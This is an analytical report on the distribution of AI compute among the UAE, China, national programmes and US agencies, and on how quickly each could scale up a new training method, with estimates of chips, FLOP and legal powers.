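The opposing view is that whoever has the machines on their territory will ultimately control them. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee warned that lifting earlier limits on chip exports would let the UAE build some of the world's most powerful AI supercomputers. Critics also doubt that G42 will keep its promises. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) cites a Financial Times report on a 2022 American intelligence assessment, according to which G42 had passed technology to Huawei that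 helped improve Chinese missiles. G42 called this "false and defamatory". The allegation is only weak evidence that the UAE would seize a data centre, because it concerns leaks to China, which are easier to hide than a seizure.

### Could the UAE seize a cluster and use it?

Suppose Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts are running and the government orders G42 to take them over. G42 could easily get into the buildings, since it built them and the state controls the police. Electricity wouldn't be a problem either. The full 5-gigawatt campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*), so the first phase would need only about 1% of that demand.

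The operators would be harder to replace. OpenAI and Oracle would presumably hold the passwords and run the software that assigns work to the chips. They could delete their models and lock the machines as soon as they expected trouble. G42's engineers could probably wipe the servers and install standard software, unless the suppliers had a way to disable the hardware remotely. But the engineers would then have to get a network of 100,000 chips working without the people who set it up, which could easily take several weeks.

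Spare parts would matter less in a short sprint. Assuming 1% of the chips failed each month, the cluster would lose about 2,000 of its 100,000 chips in two months. Engineers could keep using the rest, though each failure might interrupt a large training run. After a year or two without replacements or updates, the losses would be serious.

The government would also need researchers who understood the new method. If the method were still secret, the government wouldn't learn it by seizing OpenAI's hardware. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute has trained its own Falcon language models, and Saudi Arabia's Humain has an Arabic model called ALLaM, so neither country would start from nothing. But neither team is known to have run a training job on close to 100,000 chips.

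If all of this went perfectly from the first day, 60 days on the whole cluster at 40% of peak speed would give:

250,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 5.2 million seconds ≈ 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is slightly more than OpenAI could have got in one month at the end of 2025 by redirecting half of its inference compute. Losing the first month to repairs would halve the total. Saudi Arabia would get much less, about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 60 days if it took all 27,000 chips in Humain's programme, including the American customer's. This figure assumes that all the chips are Blackwells.

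The UAE would lose access to new American chips and probably to the compute its companies hold in the United States, where it has direct investments worth more than $1 trillion. It would also be in a dispute with its main military partner while Iran was threatening the same data centre. A government might accept these consequences if it believed the method would decide who dominated AI, but an early result from a rival's lab would rarely be that convincing.

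The UAE would do better to buy chips openly. Its agencies have been able to do so without a licence since July, and they could install the chips months before any breakthrough, without having to displace a tenant. Analysts looking for signs of an independent Emirati sprint should therefore watch what the ministries and G42 order for their own use. The government could also ask OpenAI for priority. OpenAI has signed agreements on energy, investment and public services in Abu Dhabi, and funds from the region were reportedly discussing joining its next financing round, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*.

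For now, Stargate UAE's chips should count as OpenAI's only once they are running and only to the extent that OpenAI rents them. The UAE government could stop OpenAI from using them by cutting off the power, which would be far easier than using the chips itself. If OpenAI has 5 to 7 million H100e by then, losing the whole first phase would reduce its compute by at most 4 or 5%.

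## China, Europe and other national compute programmes

China has far more AI compute than the Gulf states. By late 2026 its companies could probably use about 3.7 million H100e, including chips they rent abroad, but that total is split among many companies. OpenAI alone may have 5 to 7 million by the end of that year. Other national programmes are much smaller than China's. Most have a small fraction of one frontier lab's compute, on chips that companies own and many users share. The United States government also owns little compute, but it has legal powers over companies that own a great deal.

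### Where China's compute comes from

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips that Chinese companies had acquired by about the end of 2025 and those they could rent abroad, for an estimated total of 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A companion article estimated the total from the compute that Chinese models need and reached nearly the same number. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has a higher estimate for smuggling.

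| Source | H100e, about end of 2025 | 90% range | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | few new Nvidia chips |
| Smuggled chips, ChinaTalk | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | unknown |
| Smuggled chips, Epoch AI | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | unknown |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Huawei makes about 880,000 more |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | new American licence rule |

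Nearly half of the legal imports are H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of them, but each counts as only 0.15 H100e. That figure understates their value for inference, because H20s have high memory bandwidth.

The smuggling estimates are much less certain. Epoch AI started with indictments and press investigations, which allege that smugglers diverted almost 300,000 H100e. About nine-tenths of that comes from two cases, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other involving the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Epoch AI then guessed how much smuggling goes undetected, using detection rates from 10% to 80%. It made a separate estimate from the number of black-market dealers in China and the size of their sales, and combined the two estimates. Many of the reported sales were of a few hundred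 chips or fewer, so smuggled hardware is probably scattered among many buyers. Nvidia also wouldn't repair it, which would be a handicap in a large cluster.

Huawei makes most of China's own AI chips. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), or less than 4% of Nvidia's output. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that keeps a chip supplied with data. Half of the 2026 chips probably lack it, which makes them slower at some kinds of inference.

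If Huawei's production is steady and installation takes one quarter, about 660,000 H100e of its 2026 chips will be running by the end of the year. Using Epoch AI's smuggling estimate and leaving the rented capacity unchanged, the total is:

0.46 + 0.66 + 0.90 + 0.66 + 1.03 ≈ 3.7 million H100e

About 2.7 million of that is inside China. The sum may be too low because it leaves out anything smuggled in 2026 and the year's output from Huawei's Chinese competitors. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) provides a rough check. It quotes an analyst's estimate that overseas data centres supply about 30% of Chinese firms' AI compute, and cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of about 1 million H100e abroad at the end of 2026. Together those figures imply a total of 3.3 million.

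A Chinese official's speech, cited by a reader of the ChinaTalk article, put China's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China. It is unclear whether the official figure includes smuggled chips, so the two figures may be close partly by chance.

### Chips in Hong Kong and Malaysia

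About 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). An H200 is as fast at arithmetic as an H100, so these chips would add more than a fifth to the compute inside China if China approved their import.

The 600,000 stockpiled chips don't count towards a sprint today. At 1,450 watts per chip, they would need about 870 megawatts, and they would fill 75,000 standard eight-chip servers. Chinese companies have spare buildings, but installing that many servers would still take months. The stockpile matters more for a breakthrough in 2027, because a single decision in Beijing could release it.

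Only a little of this hardware had entered China legally. The first H200s reached ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and the internet company Tencent in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

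Renting compute abroad has also become harder for Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an American rule that took effect on 19 November requires data centres that use advanced American chips to get a licence before providing "significant" compute to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, except to American-owned buyers.

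EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) gives a threshold of 12 million TPP for certain kinds of access. TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, far fewer than any cluster that mattered in a sprint would have.

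The rule had effects within days. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, and at least two server makers suspended deliveries in South-east Asia. Tencent said its next generation of models could take longer to develop. These reports are mostly about future capacity, and it is less clear how soon existing tenants will lose access. The million H100e abroad appear usable for now, but a decision in Washington could end that access.

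ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese labs can use their rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. A commenter disagreed, and seems right about a single cluster, because engineers in Beijing can start a job in Malaysia and the chips there exchange data among themselves. Distance becomes a serious problem only when one job has to run in several countries.

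### Who holds it

ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba are probably the largest private holders of AI compute, but none publishes a count of its chips. Omdia estimated that ByteDance and Tencent each bought about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024. If all were H20s, each company got the equivalent of only about 34,000 H100s. Alibaba also designs its own chips, and ChinaTalk estimates that it has sold 470,000 of them, equivalent to about 70,000 H100s.

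Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates from satellite images that a large campus in Inner Mongolia has about 123,000 H100e of Huawei chips running. Epoch AI thinks, with little confidence, that ByteDance owns the chips. Construction could bring the site to 388,000 H100e in late 2027. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei had 81,000 H100e running at another site in the region in August, with another building due to open there in late December. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the Huawei site at 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

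The state more directly controls the three big telecom operators, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom. Together they reported about 80 exaflops of AI capacity at the end of 2024, equivalent to roughly 80,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. They have certainly added more since. Local governments have also paid for many smaller computing centres, often in partnership with a company.

TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. Each is about half as fast as an H100, so together they would equal at least 80,000 H100e. DeepSeek wants them for inference and has no current plan to train on them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei can make only about 320,000 of these chips in 2026, so DeepSeek would need at least half of that year's output.

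The developer Z.ai has opened a one-gigawatt data centre built on Chinese chips, but it is unlikely to be drawing that much power. The two sites in Inner Mongolia have around 500 H100e per megawatt. At that density, a full gigawatt would need 500,000 H100e, well over half of Huawei's output for the year. Tom's Hardware points out that China can build data centres much faster than it can make the chips to fill them.

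### Idle data centres and the attempt to pool them

China has had idle AI data centres and a shortage of AI compute at the same time. In 2025 MIT Technology Review cited Chinese reports that up to 80% of newly built computing capacity was unused, and Reuters reported that many state-backed centres used only 20 to 30% of their capacity. Yet in 2026 Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, stopped taking new subscribers to keep serving existing ones.

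Part of the explanation is that local governments built centres to attract investment, without knowing who would use them. Some centres are in remote provinces, and some have chips that few developers know how to program. The national programme *East Data, West Compute* encouraged building in the west, where power is cheap. In 2023, a year into the programme, China had 60 "intelligent computing" centres and 633 large data centres of all kinds, according to *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025).

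Utilisation figures are easy to misread. Notebookcheck (2025) put average utilisation of AI chips at 35%. If that is the share of time the chips are busy, most of the capacity is free. If it is the share of peak speed they reach, it is close to the 40% that a well-run training job achieves, and there may be no idle chips. Reported rack occupancy around Huawei's Horinger site is about 76%, but the empty racks hold no chips and so add no spare compute.

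Suppose state-backed centres own 300,000 H100e and leave three-quarters of it idle, spread over 150 sites (all three figures are guesses). Each site then has 1,500 H100e free, enough for about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 60 days. A lab could run many useful experiments on this idle compute, but it couldn't simply combine the sites into one cluster of 225,000 H100e.

Combining these sites is difficult because they use chips from different makers. Programmers have to adapt and test their code separately for software from Nvidia, Huawei and each smaller maker. A piece of the model that fits in one chip's memory may not fit in another's, and small differences in rounding can make errors hard to trace. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the Chinese software as bug-prone and poorly documented. If a run failed, an engineer would have to work out whether the fault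 lay in the new method, one maker's software or the connection between sites.

Distance is another obstacle. Light takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres through fibre, compared with microseconds for a message inside a building. That delay matters little when a training step lasts several seconds. Moving terabytes of results after each step is much harder, as SpaceX found over only ten miles.

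China has opened a network that links 40 cities, and Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* repeats the claim that it achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. That is believable for jobs that exchange little data, but would be very surprising for one large training run on mixed chips. Huawei has also released Flex:AI, software that pools idle capacity from different machines and can split one chip among ten tasks. This should help small users a lot, but a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips working on one task.

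### Could Beijing direct companies' chips to one project?

The Chinese government can override what companies want. It has kept 600,000 H200s out of the mainland while technology firms were asking for them. The state controls the telecom operators, and the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the government requisition civilian property once the country's leaders order a mobilisation. Officials would probably not need to use the law, since few Chinese companies would refuse a direct request from the top leadership.

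The Chinese state could also easily afford to compensate the country's leading AI firms for their AI revenue. Epoch AI estimates that the top six earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Based on the two American companies' August revenue, that is roughly $0.9 billion a month.

However, blocking a shipment is much simpler than running a training project. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips. DeepSeek couldn't complete a successful run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia hardware for training. Chinese chips have improved since then. Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. If the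 chips were Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, the cluster had about 38,000 H100e, less than a third of the Ulanqab site.

Officials would also have to choose a team and persuade its competitors to hand over machines, and perhaps research. The million or so H100e abroad would be the project's least dependable compute, because a visible national effort would give the US government a reason to cut off access.

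If Beijing took over all of the Ulanqab and Horinger sites, it would have about 204,000 H100e. Running at 40% of peak for 60 days, they would provide about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly less than OpenAI could have got in a month from half its inference chips at the end of 2025. Weaker software would probably lower that figure. China would be much better placed if the method needed thousands of separate runs, because the sites wouldn't have to work as one machine. Half of the compute inside the country would be about 1.3 million H100e.

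The state could therefore probably direct a large amount of private capacity, but this would take months and would work much less well for a single run than for many small ones. The best early sign of such an effort would be an order to one of the large companies to free up a whole site of Nvidia chips for another lab.

### Europe, Britain, Japan, South Korea and India

These programmes have much less hardware. The table uses sizes that governments and operators published between mid-2025 and early 2026, so the programmes are probably larger now. Its figures for older chips use ChinaTalk's conversion rates.

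| Programme | Running capacity, H100e | Owner | Usual users | Does a local team train large models? | Plans, not running capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI factories | about 35,000 in the four largest machines | EU and member states | scientists, startups, small firms | yes, mainly Mistral in France, which also uses company hardware | four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each |
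| United Kingdom | about 6,000 | universities, with state money | academics, startups, government researchers | yes, Google DeepMind, but on Google's chips | 20 times the public capacity by 2030 |
| Japan | about 6,000 public, perhaps 15,000 at SoftBank | a state research institute and SoftBank | researchers, firms, SoftBank's own team | yes, including SoftBank and NTT | more subsidised company clusters |
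| South Korea | about 28,000 from the state's first bulk purchase | state-funded, in cloud companies' data centres | universities, startups, chosen developers | yes, including LG and SK Telecom | over 260,000 Nvidia chips, mostly for companies |
| India | roughly 30,000–40,000, of mixed types | private cloud companies | startups and researchers at subsidised prices | yes, including Sarvam AI | at least 20,000 more chips |

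The programmes' running capacity totals about 125,000 H100e, a fifth of what SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025. If every programme had grown fivefold since, their combined capacity would only just match that SpaceXAI figure. Europe's largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips and serves climate scientists and physicists as well as AI developers.

The European gigafactories would change this if governments and investors build them. Five sites with 100,000 Blackwells each would together have 1.25 million H100e, about as much as Anthropic had at the end of 2025. But the sites would be in different countries, with different owners and customers, and newer labs' fleets are growing quickly.

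Governments back much more compute than they own. Epoch AI's figures roughly imply that Nvidia sold 8 or 9 million H100e in 2025. If so, the 15% that went to sovereign AI projects was more than a million H100e, about ten times the capacity in the table, although some of it is in countries the table leaves out. Neoclouds own much of this compute and can rent it to foreign labs like any other capacity.

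Public bodies, rather than companies, own the European and British machines. Scientists have to apply for time on them, often months in advance, so a minister who wanted a sprint would have to suspend hundreds of projects. South Korea has given blocks of chips to a few chosen developers and dropped some of those developers after comparing their models, so its officials and companies have practice in concentrating compute. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), using Epoch AI data, counts nine notable language models from South Korea in 2025, six from Europe, two from the United Kingdom, 104 from the United States and 62 from China.

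Countries differ more in the size of their models than in the number. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the training compute behind frontier models in Epoch AI's database. A Korean or French team could probably get a new method working at moderate scale, but to go further it would have to rent compute from the same companies as everyone else.

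### The American government's own machines

The US Department of Energy's El Capitan supercomputer has about 44,500 AMD chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. It mainly simulates nuclear weapons. Frontier, at Oak Ridge, has about 38,000 older AMD chips, which together equal about 7,000 H100s. Epoch AI notes that the national laboratories use such machines for traditional scientific computing as well as for AI.

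In October 2025 the department announced that it would work with Nvidia and Oracle to build Solstice, a system of 100,000 Blackwells (250,000 H100e) at the Argonne laboratory. Solstice would be about five times the size of El Capitan, but still small compared with OpenAI's fleet.

The laboratories, unlike many governments, have engineers who know how to keep tens of thousands of chips running, but they have much less experience of training frontier language models. Clearing El Capitan's existing jobs would interrupt weapons work, and outside researchers couldn't simply log in because much of that work is classified.

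### What Washington could claim from companies

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the most useful law for getting compute quickly. It lets the president require companies to fill government orders for national defence before other customers' orders, and it covers services as well as goods. Commerce Department rules give a company 10 to 15 working days to accept or reject such an order. A company can refuse to supply something it doesn't normally provide, but a cloud company could hardly claim that about compute. The act also protects a company from damages if obeying the order makes it break another contract.

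This could remove the legal obstacle that leases pose to a sprint. If the government ordered a tenth of the compute Google had bought by the end of 2025, it would get 500,000 H100e, more than ten times El Capitan's capacity. The government would pay for the machines and Google would keep running them, so the project wouldn't need new operators.

Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, so an analyst has to check which are in force. The government would also have to show a connection to national defence, and companies could challenge it in court. In February 2026 the Defense Department threatened to invoke the act to make Anthropic drop restrictions on military use of its models.

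Seizing a data centre would be harder. Congress let the act's original power to requisition property lapse in 1953. Another law allows the president to take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders, but it applies to "articles or materials", which may not include computing time. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from running steel mills during the Korean War because no law authorised him to take them. The government has more freedom with foreign owners, whose property it can freeze in a declared emergency, but freezing chips doesn't give it the right to use them.

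An ordinary contract might be the fastest way for the US government to get compute. The Defense Department already buys cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and any of these companies could move chips from its own internal projects to an urgent government job without breaking a customer's lease.

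## How to test whether a holder could scale up a new method quickly

A holder can sprint only if it learns the new method, has people who can make it work at scale, frees enough chips, has those chips suitably connected, and has hardware and data that suit the method. A state that orders a cloud company to hand over chips, or an owner that takes them back from a tenant, still has to meet the other conditions. Checking the conditions in this order usually saves work, since nobody needs to study a company's network if the company won't learn the method in time.

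### Learning the method

OpenAI's o1 shows how quickly a method can spread when its inventor releases a product but keeps the method secret. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely known reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 matched its scores on several tests when it came out on 20 January 2025, a gap that *How far behind are open models?* puts at 4.3 months. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's gains to a new kind of training that didn't use much more compute, so rivals mainly had to work out what OpenAI had done.

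DeepSeek spent less than 12 of those 130 days on the main reinforcement-learning runs. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a first version took about 198 hours on 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips, and R1 itself took about 80 hours on the same number, or about 142,000 chip-hours in total. An H800 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so a lab with 100,000 H100e could in principle have done the same work in an hour and a half. DeepSeek had already tried the method on a smaller model, and most of the delay presumably went into such trials and preparing the release.

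DeepSeek was also well placed to follow. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, point out that every major lab was already publishing research on longer reasoning by mid-2024. On the tests they chose, a model with downloadable parameters took 8.5 months to fully catch up with o1. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* describes R1 as the work of a lab that changed direction extremely quickly. Academics took about seven months to nearly reproduce AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Four months is therefore fast, and an analyst shouldn't assume that every holder could match it.

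Researchers track the delay by comparing closed models with open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. On Epoch AI's general capability index, the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different index and finds a lag of 3.4 months for the best open model in June. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, which developers can't see in advance.

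Hacking skills seem to spread more slowly than general ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that open-weight models lagged the frontier in these skills by 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 in 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at 6 to 7 months in October for a newer open model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous of these skills, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Interconnects put the overall gap at perhaps 3 to 5 months in July, after the Chinese developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3.

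All of these lags overstate how long it would take to scale up a published method. They include the time to train and release a whole model, and most developers of open-weight models have little compute. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI allows about three months for such a company to finish a new training run. If that is right, a four-month lag includes only about one month for learning the method, and a lab with a million H100e could train much faster. A full recipe would shorten that month too, because the lab would not have to guess which details mattered.

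These lags may be far too short for a secret method, because they are measured from when the inventor releases a model. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. With a four-month lag after release, rivals would have matched the model about eleven months after OpenAI had it. OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*. If a developer used a new method only inside the company, there would be no release to measure from, and competitors would have no product to test or imitate. The lags in *How far behind are open models?* also leave out leads that nobody has closed yet. Few methods stay secret for long, because staff who change jobs can take ideas with them, but a sprint can be over within weeks.

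A holder can appear to have learned a method when it has only copied the results. Developers can train a model on a better model's answers (usually called distillation), and Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Developers have distilled R1 with about 4 billion tokens, or pieces of words, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. A distilled model can match the original on familiar tests but do worse on private ones, or stop improving when its developer adds compute.

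The best evidence that a holder understands a method is its own small experiment in which results keep improving as the run gets longer. Outsiders seldom see such experiments before a release, so they have to rely on papers, who has hired whom, and whether the holder was already working on related ideas.

### People who can make it work at scale

The best sign of a holder's skill is a large training run that its current staff completed recently. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in unusual detail. Reflection AI, a startup that leases chips from SpaceX, trained its Beam model on 6,144 GB300s for 21.9 days. The run failed and recovered 103 times, or about once every five hours. After a typical failure, the chips took ten minutes to resume work and roughly another half hour to reach 90% of their usual speed. Only 77% of the 21.9 days went into progress that Reflection kept,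 partly because the company used the cluster for other things for 1.7 days. Its engineers raised that share to 92% in the last stretch by fixing the problems they had found earlier in the run.

Larger clusters break down more often. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a job on 100,000 GB300s would stop about every 17 minutes. With Beam's recovery times, it would almost never reach full speed. A team at that scale would need to replace failed machines without restarting the whole job, and very few people have experience doing this.

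Another sign of skill is utilisation, the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. Epoch AI puts this at 30 to 40% for large training runs, while Beam averaged 18%. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a much smaller "sovereign" model, reports 21% on up to 512 GPUs in the main stage of training, about 8% in the next stage and less than 10% in the last. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that utilisation tends to fall as models grow because the chips spend more time exchanging data or waiting for one another.

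An analyst who only counts chips can badly overrate a team. The Information reported that xAI had around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs but got only about 11% of their peak speed, according to a person who had seen an internal memo. A researcher at a rival company called that figure appallingly low, but said most of xAI's competitors struggled to exceed 40%. Fewer than 140,000 of the same chips running at 40% would match 500,000 running at 11%.

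Past success is also weaker evidence once the people behind it leave. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than seven times its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5. That suggests xAI had people who could manage a huge training run, but it has since lost pretraining staff. Its purchase of Cursor may help. Cursor used Colossus 2 for reinforcement learning on its own Composer model, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*.

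### Enough chips for long enough

How many chips are enough depends on the size of the run and on utilisation. At 40% of peak speed, one H100e delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second:

running time = FLOP needed ÷ (number of H100e × 4 × 10¹⁴)

This gives 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, for 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100e. One million H100e would deliver 10²⁵ FLOP in about 7 hours, 10²⁶ in about 3 days and 10²⁷ in about 29 days. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that all of GPT-5's training used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

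Lower utilisation lengthens the run in proportion:

| Utilisation | 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100e | 10²⁶ FLOP on 1 million H100e | H100e needed for 10²⁶ FLOP in 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 29 days | 3 days | 48,000 |
| 30% | 39 days | 4 days | 64,000 |
| 20% | 58 days | 6 days | 96,000 |
| 11% | 105 days | 11 days | 175,000 |

The table leaves out breakdowns. Beam's figures make it possible to include them. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP for each token and each parameter that the model uses to process it, and Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters at a time:

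6 × 23.4 billion parameters × 23.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Reflection's 6,144 chips equal about 15,400 H100e. Over 21.9 days, each H100e delivered about 1.15 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, about 29% of the 4 × 10¹⁴ in the formula. At that rate, 100,000 H100e would need about 100 days for 10²⁶ FLOP. Beam was Reflection's first open-weight model, and its training ran faster in the final stretch, so the average rate is probably a fair guide to what a good but inexperienced team would achieve in a hurry.

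Most holders would have to stop other work to free that many chips. Bogaart and colleagues cite an estimate that demand for the output of AI models is growing about tenfold a year, and supply only three- to fourfold. An analyst should therefore ask which jobs would stop, on what date, and who has the authority to stop them. If a company can't answer, it probably couldn't use the capacity it calls "available".

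A site's size can also overstate how much compute its holder could put on one job. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that SpaceX's largest site had 1.1 million H100e in August, enough for 10²⁷ FLOP in 26 days at 40% of peak. But Anthropic and Cursor use the site too. Even without tenants, a holder can't use every chip for one job. Reflection used 64 of the 72 chips in each rack and kept the other eight as spares, running less important work on them until they were needed. At that ratio, a job could use about 890,000 of a million chips.

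### Chips that can work together

Developers normally train a large model in one data centre because the chips exchange results at every step (Reddy, 2026, *A Link Budget for Learning*). Even within one data centre, assigning a 512-GPU job to randomly chosen machines can congest the network and make the job two to three times slower, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*.

Developers can reduce the traffic between sites with DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites merge their changes. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates that splitting a run this way adds very little computation unless the sites are numerous, short of memory and poorly connected. The estimate comes from a simulator because nobody knows the exact overhead at frontier scale. Reddy finds that the updates can still work when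 heavily compressed and that a site can miss 2% of the exchanges with little harm, but most of these results come from a simulated link and a tiny model.

A real trial on different kinds of machines did less well. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) pooled three supercomputers with different hardware, networks and queues. Communication added only 6% to the running time in one setting, but the finished model had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a model from a single site. The model was small, so this is weak evidence about frontier training. Still, a holder with several different kinds of clusters should expect to lose some quality or time if it pools them.

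The largest single job a holder has run is much better evidence of how quickly it could scale up a new method than its total compute across sites. Having all the chips in one place isn't enough either, as SpaceX found at Colossus 1, which had over 220,000 AI chips according to Tom's Hardware.

### Hardware and data that suit the method

Today's large clusters suit methods that let many chips work at the same time, which a new method might not do. *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks* describes a hypothetical breakthrough in which training becomes a long series of small steps, each depending on the last. A few dozen or a few hundred GPUs could then do all the useful work. Adding more would slow them down, so the rest of the cluster would go back to running old models.

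The advantage would then go to whoever had the fastest single chips, such as Cerebras's very large ones. If such a chip were 50 times as fast per step as the best GPU, a run that took half a year on it would take 25 years on the GPU. The essay puts the probability of this kind of shift below 25%. It rates a move towards search as more likely, with models exploring many possible solutions and learning from the best ones. Search would run well on existing clusters, but also on scattered ones.

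A shortage of data can also delay a run. Reasoning training needs difficult problems with good feedback on the answers, and Epoch AI warns that developers might not find or generate enough varied ones to keep scaling. This training can also need hardware that H100e totals leave out. In Beam's reinforcement learning, about four-fifths of the 10,500 GPUs produced practice attempts and the rest updated the model, while a separate fleet of more than 20 clusters ran the tasks the model was practising on. A company with plenty of training chips could still wait weeks for problems, software to check the answers, and machines to run the tasks.

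A holder can settle most of these doubts by running a small version of the method on its own hardware. Until then, its total compute in H100 equivalents (H100e) is only a rough guide to how quickly it could scale up, as DeepSeek found when it tried to train on Huawei chips in 2025.

### Which breakthrough favours which holder

A method that needs one giant training run favours whoever controls the largest connected cluster. At 40% of peak speed, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 480,000 H100e to finish in 60 days. The Abilene campus that OpenAI uses had 510,000 in March 2026, so it could have finished the run in 57 days. The Amazon campus in Indiana that Anthropic uses had about 470,000 at the end of 2025 and would have needed 62 days. SpaceX has enough chips at Colossus 2, but at 11% utilisation the whole site would take 95 days, even if no tenants were using it.

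If the method needs many small experiments, a holder can use scattered clusters. An experiment of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 1,000 H100e about 29 days, so 100,000 H100e could run a hundred of them at once, in different buildings and countries. The holder is then less likely to run short of chips than of people or AI agents who can design the experiments and interpret the results. Frontier labs have the most practice, since they already spend most of their research compute on experiments. But a Chinese firm with ten medium-sized sites would be at much less of a disadvantage than in a giant run, and a well-staffed university group could take part.

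The o1 breakthrough began on this smaller scale. CoreWeave's roughly 31,000 uncommitted H100e could have supplied the chip-hours for R1's main runs in under five hours. OpenAI then scaled up quickly. Four months after o1's release, its o3 model used ten times as much training compute as o1, and that figure almost certainly refers to the reasoning stage. This is probably the closest example of a sprint so far. A small team could have taken part at the start and dropped out a few months later, when the runs became too large for its cluster.

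The gains from other breakthroughs might come mainly from running many AI agents, which are finished models that work on long tasks with little supervision. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord argues from OpenAI's benchmark data that increasing inference compute 100-fold typically brings the same gain as increasing reinforcement-learning compute 10,000-fold. If a new method increased inference's advantage, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could respond quickly because they already run models for customers on suitable chips. Changing which requests those chips serve would take much less work than building a training cluster, and slow links between sites would hardly matter.

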